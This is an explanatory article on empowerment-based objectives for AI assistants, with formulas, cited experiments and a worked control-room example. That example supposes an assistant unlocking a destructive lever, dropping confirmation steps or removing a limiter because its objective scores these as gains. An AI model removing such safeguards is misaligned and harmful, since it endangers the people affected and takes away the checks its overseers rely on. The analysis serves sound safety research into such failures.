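# Human-empowerment objectives and dangerous or irreversible levers

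## Human empowerment as a goal for an AI assistant

A human-empowerment objective rewards an AI assistant for increasing what a person can do and lets the person decide how to use that ability. The more common design has the assistant infer what the person wants and help achieve it. Researchers have tried human-empowerment objectives on simulated robots, video-game companions, a simulated spacecraft that a person and a program steer together, and programming assistants built on language models. Most versions use empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of how much influence a person's actions can have on the world. Its formula has no term for whether that influence benefits anyone, so dangerous controls pose a problem for these objectives.

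### Helping without guessing the goal

An assistant that serves a person's goal first has to find out what the goal is. A common technique is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches the person act and estimates a reward function (a numerical description of what the person wants) that would explain the behaviour. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) lists several reasons this can go wrong, including that people pursue their own goals badly, do not always know what those goals are, and change their minds. An assistant that optimises a slightly mistaken reward function can do direct harm. In assistance games, a related framework, the assistant starts out unsure of the person's utility function and learns it through interaction. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, make the more basic objection that this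 framework assumes a true utility function exists and that behaviour can reveal it, and they cite work that disputes this.

A wrong guess about a person's goal can also leave them worse off than no help. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) built a grid world in *AvE* (short for "Assistance via Empowerment") where a simulated person walks towards a goal and an assistant can move blocks that are too heavy for the person. The assistant sees the blocks and the person but has to infer the goal. When it guessed wrongly, it sometimes moved a block onto the goal. The person then waited in an adjacent cell, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and they stayed stuck until the trial timed out. An assistant that tried to keep as many places as possible within the person's reach would have moved the block away.

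Part of the case for empowerment is about autonomy. Du and colleagues describe a person who wants to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the other end, or it could clear a path and let them walk. An assistant that pursues the person's goal has no particular reason to clear the path. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* compares the ideal assistant to a good parent, who equips a child to make important decisions rather than prescribing the best outcome. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to programming. A coding assistant writes a long block, and the programmer accepts it and then has to repair the part that rested on a wrong assumption. Clarifying questions would help but interrupt the work, so Ellis and colleagues train the assistant to write the predictable part and stop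 when the programmer has a real decision to make.

These arguments are good when there are many possible goals or the assistant's list of them is wrong. Du and colleagues concede that goal inference does better when the list is short and correct. Their grid also makes the case easier than it will be elsewhere, because every cell is harmless to stand in, so giving the person access to more cells does them no damage.

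### Measuring influence in bits

Empowerment came out of the study of artificial life. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a single utility function that could guide any organism or robot, so that designers would not have to write a new one for every task. Their second paper that year, *Empowerment*, gives the motivating cases. A bacterium does better with more sugar, a chimpanzee with higher status, and a person with more money. In the board game Othello, players improved once they understood mobility, the number of moves open to them. In each case the creature or player gains options. Klyubin and colleagues summed up the rule as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

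To turn the rule into a number, they describe an agent and its surroundings as a loop. The agent acts, the action changes the world, the change affects what the agent's sensors register, and the agent acts again in response. They then cut the loop open by letting the agent choose any sequence of *n* actions, regardless of what its sensors register in the meantime. They ask how much someone who reads the agent's sensor *n* steps later could learn about which sequence it chose. The number *n* is the horizon, or how many steps ahead they measure effects.

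Two ideas from Claude Shannon's theory of communication make the question exact. The first is mutual information: the average amount by which knowledge of one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. For an action *A* and a later observation *S*, the mutual information is

$$I(A;S)=\sum_{a,s}p(a)\,p(s\mid a)\,\log_2\frac{p(s\mid a)}{\sum_{a'}p(a')\,p(s\mid a')}$$

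Here *p(a)* is how often the agent takes each action, and *p(s | a)* is how likely each observation is after that action. The second idea is channel capacity. Engineers treat a telephone line as a channel from sender to receiver, and its capacity is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing the signals could achieve. Klyubin and colleagues treat the world itself as a channel, with the agent's actions at one end and its later observations at the other. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

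$$\mathcal{E}=\max_{p(a_t^n)}I(A_t^n;\,S_{t+n})$$

where the superscript marks a sequence of *n* actions that starts at time *t*.

A box has two buttons. The left one lights a green lamp and the right one lights a red lamp. If a person presses each half the time, an observer who cannot see the buttons has 1 bit of uncertainty about which one the person pressed. The lamp removes all of it, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the person presses the left button nine times in ten, the observer could usually guess correctly without the lamp, and the mutual information drops to about 0.47 bits. The even split gives the highest mutual information, so the person's empowerment is 1 bit. If both buttons light the green lamp, empowerment is zero. If the original wiring has a fault that makes each button light the wrong lamp one time in ten, empowerment is about 0.53 bits, because the person still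 has two options but cannot rely on either.

When chance plays no part, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes that the agent can bring about and tell apart. Klyubin and colleagues calculated this for an agent that moves one cell at a time on an endless grid and senses its own position. It can reach 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits. Adding an immovable box lowers the agent's empowerment nearby by closing off some routes. If the agent can push the box and sense where it is, empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because each combination of agent position and box position counts as a separate outcome. This gain disappears if the agent cannot sense the box.

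The box serves no purpose in that world, yet the agent gains empowerment from it. In their other 2005 paper, the same researchers imagine an animal in total darkness that can produce a flash visible to its own eyes. Selection for empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash is useful. They consider this indifference to usefulness an advantage, because a measure that does not depend on what actions and states mean can apply to any body in any environment. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) accordingly describes empowerment as the options available and visible to the organism. Researchers who apply empowerment to assistance usually replace the sensor reading with the state of the world, and then someone has to decide which differences between states count.

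### What a person could do

The formula takes the maximum over every possible way of choosing actions, so the person's habits don't affect the result. Someone who has pressed only the left button for ten years still has 1 bit of empowerment, because the right button would work if they pressed it. The even split between the buttons is part of the measuring procedure, like the test signal an engineer sends down a cable to find out how much it can carry. Du and colleagues call it a probing distribution and note that it never generates behaviour. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, likewise use it to score a state without implying anything about what the human will do there.

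*Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, explains that an agent seeking empowerment acts on a different distribution from the maximising one. In the simplest version, the agent computes the empowerment of each state it could reach next and moves to the one with the highest value. The 2005 papers can mislead on this point because both describe the maximising distribution as one the agent "should follow" to get the most information into its sensors, which sounds like advice.

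Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, illustrate the difference with a cliff. An agent may rate a position at the edge highly because being there adds the option of jumping. It does not jump, because the fall would break it or leave it with a long climb back. If its movements are noisy and it might fall by accident, it values the edge somewhat less and stays a little further away.

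In the cliff example, the same agent scores the edge and decides whether to jump. With an assistant, the program scores the person's situation, but the person decides what to do. People do not choose their actions by computing their own empowerment, and they sometimes do things they did not intend. The example therefore explains why a robot with this objective would avoid going over the edge itself, but it gives much less reason to think a person would be safe if the robot cleared a path to the edge for them.

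*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* defines "effective empowerment" as the mutual information between a person's actions and future states under the person's actual behaviour, whereas the usual definition takes the maximum over possible behaviours. This makes the quantity easier to estimate from data, but it also means that a control the person never touches adds nothing to the score. Heitzig and Potham's measure adds up how reliably a person could reach each of many possible goals. It also depends on behaviour, but through a human model, which is the assistant's assumptions about how a person with a given goal would act.

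### Three channels for Asimov's three laws

Salge and Polani's cliff example is part of a larger proposal, which is the clearest early statement of human empowerment as a guide for machines. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws require a robot to keep humans from harm, to obey them unless that would cause harm, and to protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two duties. Robots can't reliably interpret a word like "harm", and even courts argue over its meaning. Salge and Polani therefore replace the verbal laws with three channel capacities for the robot to keep high.

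The robot's own empowerment measures how much its actions can affect what its sensors detect. A broken robot can affect nothing, so its empowerment is zero, and a robot that keeps its empowerment high will avoid being destroyed. This stands in for Asimov's third law. But pursuing only its own empowerment can drive the robot away from people. In one simulation, a safety mechanism turns the robot off whenever a human comes close, so the robot's empowerment falls sharply around the person.

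"Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics" replaces the first law with human empowerment, the capacity of the channel from the person's actions to the person's sensors. The robot chooses its own actions to raise the person's empowerment. In the simulation, a laser bars the person's way, and the robot can block the beam with its body without being damaged. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, but only if the person is near enough to use the gap. In a related dungeon game, a computer-controlled companion that acts to raise the player's empowerment kills enemies that are about to shoot the player.

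The third capacity, which Salge and Polani call transfer empowerment, runs from the human's actions to the robot's sensors and serves part of the second law's purpose. It keeps the robot where the person can influence it, and it rewards predictable responses, from which the person can learn gestures that work as commands. They prefer this direction to the reverse because control over anything the two share is limited, so a robot that maximised its influence on the human would have a reason to take control away from the person.

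Salge and Polani do not present the three quantities as a complete ethics for robots. The robot needs a workable model of what the human can do and perceive, and a suitable horizon. A short horizon is enough to stop a bullet, but restrictions that reduce freedom now and prevent damage later, such as the environmental laws they mention, require a longer one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also do not claim that empowerment is a safe objective by itself.

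The laser simulation shows why the caution matters. The beam there is only an obstacle, and the robot helps by blocking it. If the same beam kept people away from a hazard whose effects lay beyond the robot's planning horizon or outside its model of the world, the robot would make the same calculation and still step into the beam.

### A control room with one locked lever

For example, an operator might sit at a panel with eight ordinary settings, such as ventilation speeds. Each setting produces a state of the plant that the operator can tell from the other seven, and the operator can always switch to another setting afterwards. With no randomness and a horizon of one step, the operator has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment.

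The panel also has a lever. Pulling it leads to exactly one outcome, the destruction of the plant, after which the eight settings permanently stop working. The lever has three safeguards: a lock that disables it, a cover over the handle, and a confirmation step in which the operator must approve the pull before it takes effect. In other applications, the lever might be an administrator's password, a permission to move money, or a software tool that deletes records.

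The assistant cannot pull the lever, but it can unlock it, remove its cover or drop its confirmation step. An assistant that inferred goals would probably conclude that the operator does not want the plant destroyed, and so would have no reason to unlock the lever. An assistant that maximises the operator's empowerment is designed not to infer what the operator wants. Whether it removes a safeguard depends on how its objective scores the extra outcome this makes possible, how far ahead it looks, what it assumes the operator will do with an unlocked lever, and what other terms its designers have added to the objective.

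## How the measures score a dangerous lever

### One more outcome

With the lever locked, the operator has eight settings and 3 bits of empowerment. If the assistant unlocks it, the operator can bring about a ninth outcome, and the score over a one-step horizon rises to log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. The assistant would gain the same 0.17 bits by adding a ninth ventilation speed, because the calculation uses only the number of outcomes the operator can produce and tell apart.

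*Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky 2026, a working draft) proves that such a count gives the exact empowerment in any world without chance. The option count therefore equals the channel capacity, whether the panel is locked or unlocked.

The lever's score depends heavily on which differences between outcomes the designers choose to record. Suppose one of the eight settings turns the fans off, and the designers record only the air flow. A destroyed plant then looks the same as a plant with its fans off, so unlocking the lever adds no empowerment. Suppose instead that they record the wreckage in detail, and the operator can produce 56 distinguishable wrecks by choosing how far to pull. The operator now has 64 possible outcomes, so unlocking the lever raises empowerment from 3 bits to 6. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026)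 include this choice in the formula as a "sensor", a matrix that picks out the parts of the future state an agent cares about controlling, and the mathematics works with any sensor.

The gain from unlocking the lever also depends on how reliably it works. If the lever works only half the time and otherwise leaves the plant on its current setting, unlocking it adds 0.04 bits. If it works one time in ten, unlocking it adds 0.007 bits. An assistant could raise the gain to the full 0.17 bits by repairing the mechanism so that the lever destroys the plant every time.

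### Why an extra option never lowers capacity

The small gain in the control room is an instance of a general rule. Capacity is a maximum over all the ways a person could choose actions. Before the assistant unlocks the lever, those ways are the probability distributions over the eight settings. Afterwards they are the distributions over the eight settings and the lever. Every old distribution is still available, since the operator can give the lever a probability of zero, and it yields the same mutual information as before. The new maximum therefore runs over a larger collection that contains all the old candidates:

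$$\max_{p\ \text{on}\ \mathcal{A}\cup\{\ell\}} I(A;S)\;\ge\;\max_{p\ \text{on}\ \mathcal{A}} I(A;S)$$

where 𝒜 is the set of ordinary settings and ℓ is the lever. Nothing about the outcome of ℓ enters the argument. At the moment when the assistant offers an option, the option can add to the score or leave it unchanged.

The argument holds only if the old actions still work as they did before, and slips can break that condition. Suppose the operator's hand accidentally catches the unlocked lever once in every hundred presses of an ordinary button. Empowerment is then about 3.10 bits, which is still more than the 3 bits of the locked panel. The score drops below 3 bits only when the operator destroys the plant by accident more than about once in 35 presses. The formula treats an accidental explosion as noise, which lowers the score by the same amount whether the unintended result is a ruined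 plant or a fan running at an unwanted speed. Even this small reduction appears only if the designers include slips in their model of the channel.

How much the lever adds depends on what else the person can do. When nobody could confuse its outcome with any other, and the existing controls have a capacity of *C* bits, Shannon's rule for combining separate channels gives

$$C_{\text{new}}=\log_2\!\left(2^{C}+1\right)$$

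With *C* = 3, this gives 3.17 bits, as before. If faults in the wiring left the operator with only 1 bit over the eight settings, the lever would raise the score to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, a gain of 0.58. If none of the other controls worked, the lever would add 1 bit. By this measure, access to a destructive control adds most to the score of the person with the least influence over anything else.

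### Longer horizons

With more than one step, designers can count final states or whole histories. The original definition by Klyubin and colleagues uses the final state. After ten steps the plant is either in one of its eight settings or destroyed, so unlocking the lever still adds 0.17 bits.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count trajectories, the full sequences of states along the way, so two routes to the same final state are separate outcomes. With the lever locked, the operator can produce 8*ᵀ* trajectories in *T* steps, which is 3*T* bits. With it unlocked, the operator at each step can choose a setting and carry on, or pull the lever, after which there is only one possible continuation because no control works any more. The number of trajectories *N* therefore follows the rule

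$$N_T=8N_{T-1}+1,\qquad N_0=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad N_T=\frac{8^{T+1}-1}{7}$$

Unlocking the panel raises the number of possible trajectories from 8 to 9 over one step and from 64 to 73 over two. This is a gain of 0.17 bits over one step and 0.19 over two. The gain never exceeds log₂(8/7), or about 0.193 bits, however long the horizon.

A lever that ends everything still adds to the score, even though pulling it removes every later choice. Every trajectory that was possible with the panel locked remains possible once it is unlocked, and the operator gains the trajectories that include pulling the lever. The lever adds fewer trajectories than it would if the operator could go on choosing after pulling it.

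Over the longer horizon, the lever does score differently from a harmless addition. A ninth ventilation speed is available again at every step, so it adds 0.17 bits each time, or 1.70 bits over ten steps, while the lever adds 0.19. An assistant that could make only one change to the panel would add the ventilation speed. If it could make both changes, it would, because each raises the score.

Another way of handling time gives the opposite result. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) defines a generalised empowerment in which the designer can leave a gap between the last action and the first observation. Suppose the ventilation drifts back to a default speed within an hour, and the assistant checks the plant an hour after the operator makes a single choice. With the lever locked, all eight settings have led to the same state by then,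 so empowerment is zero. Unlocking the lever adds a second possible state, in which the plant is destroyed. This raises empowerment to 1 bit, all of which comes from the operator's ability to destroy the plant.

The eight settings lose their value here because their effects fade. Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017), in *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, found the same pattern in a linear system, where only a recent stretch of the control signal contributed to empowerment. An irreversible outcome does not fade, so the longer the gap, the larger the share of a person's empowerment that consists of permanent effects.

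### Controls with a range

Counting outcomes stops working for a dial, which has infinitely many positions. Researchers make the problem finite by limiting how hard the person can act and how precisely anyone can read the result. Shah and colleagues add noise to the reading, and the 2017 paper by Tiomkin and colleagues caps the total power of the control signal, since the mutual information would otherwise have no upper bound. Power here means the squared size of the action. As *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) points out, there is a known formula for the capacity of a continuous channel only in a few special cases. One of them is the linear Gaussian channel, in which the resulting state is the action multiplied by a gain *g*, plus noise that follows a bell curve. For a single dial,

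$$C=\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{g^2P}{N}\right)$$

where *P* is the power of the action and *N* is the power of the noise. The fraction is the signal-to-noise ratio.

Suppose the operator also has a temperature dial, with a limiter that keeps each turn small. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, the dial gives 3.33 bits of empowerment. The assistant removes the limiter, and the same turn now changes the temperature ten times as much. The signal power rises a hundredfold, so the ratio becomes 10,000 and empowerment rises to 6.64 bits. Removing the limiter gains the assistant 3.31 bits, nearly twenty times what it gained by unlocking the lever.

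The score still depends on the number of distinguishable outcomes, but unlike with the lever, that number now grows with the size of the effect. With the limiter in place, the operator could reliably produce about 10 temperatures that could be told apart despite the noise. Without it there are about 100, because the range has grown and the noise has not. Each further tenfold increase in gain adds another 3.32 bits. The formula does not account for whether the plant can survive the new range.

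The empowerment gained by removing the limiter depends heavily on where the noise comes from. If half comes from the gauge and half from the operator's unsteady hand, removing the limiter magnifies the unsteadiness along with the intended movement, so the signal-to-noise ratio rises only from 100 to about 198 and empowerment from 3.33 bits to 3.82. A powerful control therefore adds much less empowerment when it is hard to use accurately. This gives some protection against imprecise levers, but none against a dangerous one that works exactly as the person directs.

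### Why unstable positions score highly

The temperature dial's gain is a property of the dial itself. In most physical systems, gain also depends on the system's state, because the same push can have little effect in one position and determine the outcome in another. Tiomkin and colleagues (2023) show that empowerment can be computed from this state-dependent gain.

They start by working out how the system would move if the agent did nothing. Then they calculate how far a small action at step *r* would shift the state at a later step *s*. The action first changes the state through the control gain at that moment, and each following step stretches or shrinks the change:

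$$\frac{\partial x_s}{\partial a_r}=\left[\prod_{\tau=r+2}^{s}\nabla f(x_{\tau-1})\right]g(x_r)$$

Here *f* describes how the system moves by itself, ∇*f* is its sensitivity to a small change of state, and *g* is the control gain. The calculation collects these numbers for all the actions and later states into one matrix, and breaks the matrix down into independent directions of influence, each of which behaves like a dial. Capacity is then

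$$C=\max_{\sigma_i\ge 0,\ \sum_i\sigma_i=P}\ \tfrac12\sum_i\ln(1+\rho_i\sigma_i)$$

where *ρᵢ* reflects how strongly direction *i* responds and *σᵢ* is its share of the power. The best allocation gives more power to the responsive directions and may give none to the weakest. (With the natural logarithm the result is in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.) When a system tends to magnify small changes, the products in the sensitivity formula grow, and so does empowerment.

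The standard illustration is a pendulum on a rigid rod that can swing all the way round. Gravity pulls the rod back after a push when it hangs straight down, but carries it further in the direction it starts to fall when it stands upright. If the rod is one metre long with its weight at the end, a brief push at the top moves it about 2.3 times as far in half a second as the same push at the bottom. Where the noise is small, this makes empowerment about 1.2 bits higher at the top. Tiomkin and colleagues (2017) make the same comparison in terms of states, and find that an agent with a weak motor can steer to more of them from the top than from the bottom.

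In the 2023 paper, the agent had a motor too weak to lift the pendulum directly and a horizon of half a second. At each moment it chose the torque that would most increase its empowerment, with no reward for being upright. Starting from the bottom, it swung the pendulum back and forth at full torque for about 13 seconds until the pendulum reached the top, then held it there with very small corrections. The same method brought a double pendulum, with a motor only at the joint between the two links, to rest with both links pointing up. Other researchers had already reported the swing-up. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, the 2012 paper that extended the measure beyond small discrete worlds, used the inverted pendulum as a test. *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017) used a different estimation method to train a controller that also swung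 the pendulum up reliably, and gives the same explanation, that the upright position offers the most influence over the state.

These agents can seek out an unstable position and stay there successfully because they correct each small deviation before it grows. A person has less protection, as at the cliff edge. An assistant that uses the same formula to raise the operator's empowerment has a reason to move the plant to a point where small adjustments, and therefore also small mistakes, have large consequences.

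The result rests on a linear approximation that assumes small actions and a smooth response, so it covers only some dangerous controls. A temperature dial near a runaway reaction and a trading account funded largely with borrowed money both fit these assumptions. The locked lever does not, because it has one outcome and no intermediate positions. Pulling it has an enormous effect for very little effort, but the operator gains only one new outcome, so the exact capacity still rises by 0.17 bits.

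### Measuring spread instead of capacity

Exact capacity takes too long to compute for many uses, and Du and colleagues wanted an assistant that could learn while people played a landing game with it. They replaced empowerment with the variance proxy, which measures how far apart the final states of simulated runs are. Earlier work had simulated random actions and counted the different states they reached, but in a continuous world almost every run ends in a slightly different state, so a count gives little information.

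The program simulates random action sequences from the current state up to the horizon. It records the final states as lists of numbers, pools those numbers and computes their variance, the average squared distance from the mean. In the landing game, it used ten random sequences at each state and computed the variance from only the spacecraft's final positions. The program multiplies the variance by a coefficient and adds the result to the assistant's other rewards.

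To apply the variance proxy to the control room, someone has to give each outcome a number. If the eight settings are numbered 1 to 8 and each is equally likely, their variance is 5.25. If the designers record the destroyed plant as 100, perhaps because that is the temperature it reaches, unlocking the lever raises the variance to about 905, or about 172 times as high. The same change raises capacity by less than 6 per cent.

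When each of *n* outcomes is equally likely, adding one at a distance *d* from their mean changes the variance *V* to

$$V_{\text{new}}=\frac{n}{n+1}\left(V+\frac{d^2}{n+1}\right)$$

The variance proxy squares each outcome's distance from the mean, so an outcome far from the rest dominates the score. Adding an outcome close to the mean reduces it. For example, adding a ventilation speed halfway between the fourth and the fifth lowers the variance from 5.25 to 4.67, although the operator now has nine choices. The rule that an extra option never lowers the score therefore does not hold for the proxy, and an assistant that uses the proxy could raise its score by removing a moderate setting.

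The numbers assigned to the outcomes matter as much as the choice of outcomes. If the designers record a destroyed plant as 0, because every instrument reads zero, unlocking the lever gives a variance of only 6.67. If they track only the fans, which jam at speed 4 when the plant is destroyed, unlocking the lever lowers the score slightly. Capacity does not have this problem, because the mutual information stays the same whatever numbers are used, as long as each outcome has a different one.

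With only ten random sequences, the estimate also depends on chance. If each sequence is a single step and all nine actions are equally likely, there is a 31 per cent chance that none of the ten includes the lever pull. The estimate is then around 5. If exactly one includes it, the estimate is around 825. An assistant trained on these estimates would therefore receive a very large reward for an unlocked lever on some occasions and none on others.

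Du and colleagues state two assumptions: that noise is the same in every state, and that it is small compared with the effects of the actions. The Gaussian formula shows why the proxy needs them. In a Gaussian channel, the total variance of the outcome is the signal power plus the noise power, so

$$C=\tfrac12\log_2\frac{\mathrm{Var}(S)}{N}$$

If *N* is the same everywhere, a state with a higher variance also has a higher capacity, so the proxy ranks states correctly. Du and colleagues compared the proxy with the known empowerment of a pendulum and found that both were highest in the upright position. They left a rigorous study of the proxy's properties for future work. A pendulum is a favourable test because its response is smooth, whereas the lever produces eight outcomes close together and one far away. When the lever raises the variance from 5.25 to 905, the Gaussian formula gives a gain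 of 3.7 bits, but the true gain is 0.17 bits.

When noise varies between states, the proxy can reward a loss of control. Suppose a machine does not respond to the operator and ends at 0 or 200 depending on a coin flip. The variance of its outcomes is 10,000, but the operator's empowerment is zero because no action makes any difference. In a real plant, an assistant could raise the variance by disconnecting a regulator that keeps the temperature steady. Exact empowerment does not have this flaw because, as Tiomkin and colleagues stress in their 2023 paper, it counts the diversity an agent can produce intentionally, not diversity that comes from chance.

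### A board of useless switches

A control can also score highly without having any important effect. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this with a simple world. A person stands in a hub connected to four rooms, and entering each room is a goal the person might have. There is also a board with seven on-off switches unrelated to these goals. The robot can make either the doors or the switches work, but not both. The person has three steps.

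If the robot activates the switches, the person has eight possible moves at each step: flip one of the seven switches or do nothing. Three steps therefore give 8³ = 512 trajectories, or 9 bits. If the robot activates the doors, the person can enter any of the four rooms at the first, second or third step, or stay in the hub throughout. That gives 13 trajectories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore activates the switches, and the person cannot reach any of the four goals. Adding switches or steps widens the gap without limit.

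The doors score badly partly because a person who enters a room stays there, so each route ends in the same way as a pull of the lever. The board still scores higher if only final states are counted. Three steps can leave it in 64 configurations (6 bits), while the person at the doors can end up in five places (2.32 bits).

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues designed this world to make the two scores differ, so it cannot show how often they would differ in practice. They also compared empowerment with how much an observer could learn about the person's goal by watching what happened, using simulations in 1,000 sets of randomly generated one-step environments. Every outcome in these environments was a possible goal, which rules out useless switches. The same state scored highest on both measures in 57.8 per cent of the sets.

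Csaky proves a similar result for an agent that increases its own empowerment, showing that it can choose to control something irrelevant without learning what it needed to know. He proposes a test in which the agent treats a controllable feature as relevant only if changing it would help the agent learn what it needs to know or would alter its expected reward. This test would exclude the switches, but the lever would pass easily because the test uses the size of the change in reward and ignores its direction. Csaky's full method also includes a reward for the task, which would discourage the agent from pulling the lever, but an assistant that does not try to learn what the person wants has no such reward.

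In the control room, three harmless on-off switches that each light a lamp would add 3 bits, far more than the lever does, because they would multiply the operator's eight outcomes by eight. An assistant that maximises the option count would spend most of its effort on trivial controls like these, and it would also unlock the lever if doing so took no effort.

### Variety, distance and danger

A comparison of possible ninth options for the panel separates what the measures reward:

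| Ninth option | Capacity, one step (bits) | Trajectories, ten steps (bits) | Variance, one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 30.00 | 5.25 |
| Ventilation speed at 4.5 | 3.17 | 31.70 | 4.67 |
| Ventilation speed at 9 | 3.17 | 31.70 | 6.67 |
| Lever, with destruction recorded as 100 | 3.17 | 30.19 | 905 |

None of these measures contains a term for harm, so none rewards danger itself. Option count and noiseless capacity reward only variety, and over ten steps they score the harmless additions clearly higher than the lever. The variance proxy rewards distance, and disasters often lie far from the normal range, so it is the most likely of the three to lead an assistant to favor a destructive control. However, an improvement equally far from the normal range would score just as well.

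Shah and colleagues informally describe a highly empowered agent as one with the potential to have a large effect on the world. This is fair for a dial with a fixed amount of noise, where a wider range gives the person more distinguishable results. It is misleading for a lever with a single outcome, which adds the same amount to capacity whether it destroys the plant or rings a bell. Empowerment therefore favours high-variance effects when the person can produce them precisely with a continuous control, and the variance proxy favours them when the designers record the effect as a large number. Exact empowerment excludes random variation, so it does not favour effects that merely vary at random.

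The difference affects how large a penalty is needed to deter the assistant from unlocking the lever. Under one-step capacity, unlocking it raises the score exactly as much as adding one ventilation speed, so any penalty larger than that increase would work. Under the variance proxy, with destruction recorded as 100, unlocking it raises the score about 635 times as much as adding a speed recorded as 9, so a penalty sized for capacity would have almost no effect.

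## What assistants trained on these measures have done

The control-room figures are calculations of what an objective rewards, and a trained assistant may behave differently. Researchers have trained or tested such assistants in a block-moving grid, a landing game, a simulated kitchen and a code editor. Only the landing game could end in disaster, and the assistant's reward in that game already depended on landing successfully.

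### Freeing a trapped person

Du and colleagues first tested their method in the grid world with heavy blocks. They trapped the simulated person either in a corner behind two blocks or in the centre with a block on each side, and ran 100 trials with random goals. A trial failed if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps. The assistant assumed only that the person could move into any free neighbouring cell. To score a position, it simulated 1,000 trajectories, counted the distinct final arrangements of the person and blocks, and took the logarithm of that count.

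The other assistants inferred the goal from a list of candidates. The table gives the share of trials in which the person reached the goal, with the average number of steps in brackets.

| Assistant | Person in corner | Person in centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal included | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
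| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Variance proxy | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |
| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

The step counts leave out failed trials, so the 2.27 steps for the longest list cover only the half of its trials that succeeded. It is fairer to compare empowerment with the short, correct list, which also succeeded every time. Empowerment took nearly twice as many steps as that list from the centre. The variance proxy took even longer, and its inaccuracy occasionally led the assistant to block the goal.

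Every cell was harmless and the assistant could move a misplaced block again, so the trials could not show whether the assistant would leave a block in place because of what was behind it.

### Sharing the controls of a lander

The second experiment used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft with one main thruster and two side thrusters and tries to land it between two flags. A crash ends the game. The assistant shared the controls with the player. It received the player's last 20 inputs but not the location of the landing site. It replaced an input when it estimated that another action was better by more than a set margin.

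Du and colleagues built the assistant's reward from two parts:

$$R(s_a,s_h)=R_{\text{original}}(s_a,s_h)+c_{\text{emp}}\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h)$$

Here *s_a* and *s_h* are the states of the assistant and the person, and *c_emp* is the weight on the person's empowerment. The first term covers anything the designers want regardless of the person's goal. Their example is a robot's need to avoid collisions, so they did not rely on empowerment for safety. In the landing game, the first term rewarded a successful landing at the right site, and the variance proxy, with a weight of 0.001, replaced empowerment.

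The first tests used simulated players, each with a different fault. One player took a wrong action 30 per cent of the time, which is the closest these studies come to testing slips. It landed 11.6 per cent of the time alone, 8.5 per cent with an assistant that lacked the empowerment term, and 30.7 per cent with an assistant that had it. The term also helped a player that did nothing and one that never used the main thruster. It made no real difference for a player that kept repeating its last action (37.3 per cent with the term, 38.4 without).

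The user study had 20 participants aged 21 to 49. Each practised for 25 games and then played 50 with each of two assistants, one trained with the empowerment term and one without. The researchers varied the order and did not tell participants how the assistants differed. Both assistants had already trained for 500 games with a simulated player, and they kept learning as the participant played. Participants landed 33 per cent of the time with the empowerment term and 17 per cent without it (p < 0.0001).

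People succeeded more often with the assistant meant to increase their control, but the survey did not clearly show that they felt more in control. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their control over the lander at 4.7 with the empowerment assistant and 3.6 with the other, but this difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions. The only difference that remained significant was that participants agreed more strongly that the empowerment assistant made parts of the task easier. Their comments suggest that this was because it kept the craft steadier, but that it also took away some of their control over the side thrusters.

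Of these experiments, this one is closest to the locked lever, because the player could crash the craft at any time and a crash is irreversible. However, the player had every thruster setting from the start, so the assistant never decided whether to hand over a new and dangerous control. The assistant could also override a bad input before the craft hit the ground, whereas the control-room assistant cannot stop the operator once it has unlocked the lever.

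When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the assistant overrode the player and hovered, which prevented landing. Hovering avoids a crash, so in this game the behaviour that scored well on the variance proxy also happened to be safe. The proxy would conflict with safety in a control room whose designers recorded the destroyed plant as 100. Du and colleagues call for safety procedures and strict certification before anyone uses the method outside a simulation.

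### Learning the score from behaviour

Random simulations become a poor guide when there are many objects to move. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* replaces them with an estimate that the assistant learns from watching the person act. One neural network learns to pick out the future state that really followed a given situation and human action, from a batch that includes unrelated states. A second network does the same without seeing the human action. If the first network does much better, the person's action carried information about the future. The difference between the two approximates

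$$\log\frac{P(s^+\mid s,a^{H})}{P(s^+\mid s)}$$

where *s* is the current state, *a^H* the person's action and *s⁺* a later state. The average of this quantity is the effective empowerment at that moment. The assistant maximises its sum over time, with later moments counting for less, so it has a reason to prepare situations in which the person will have influence later. When the researchers removed this concern for later steps, the assistant did far worse in the grid.

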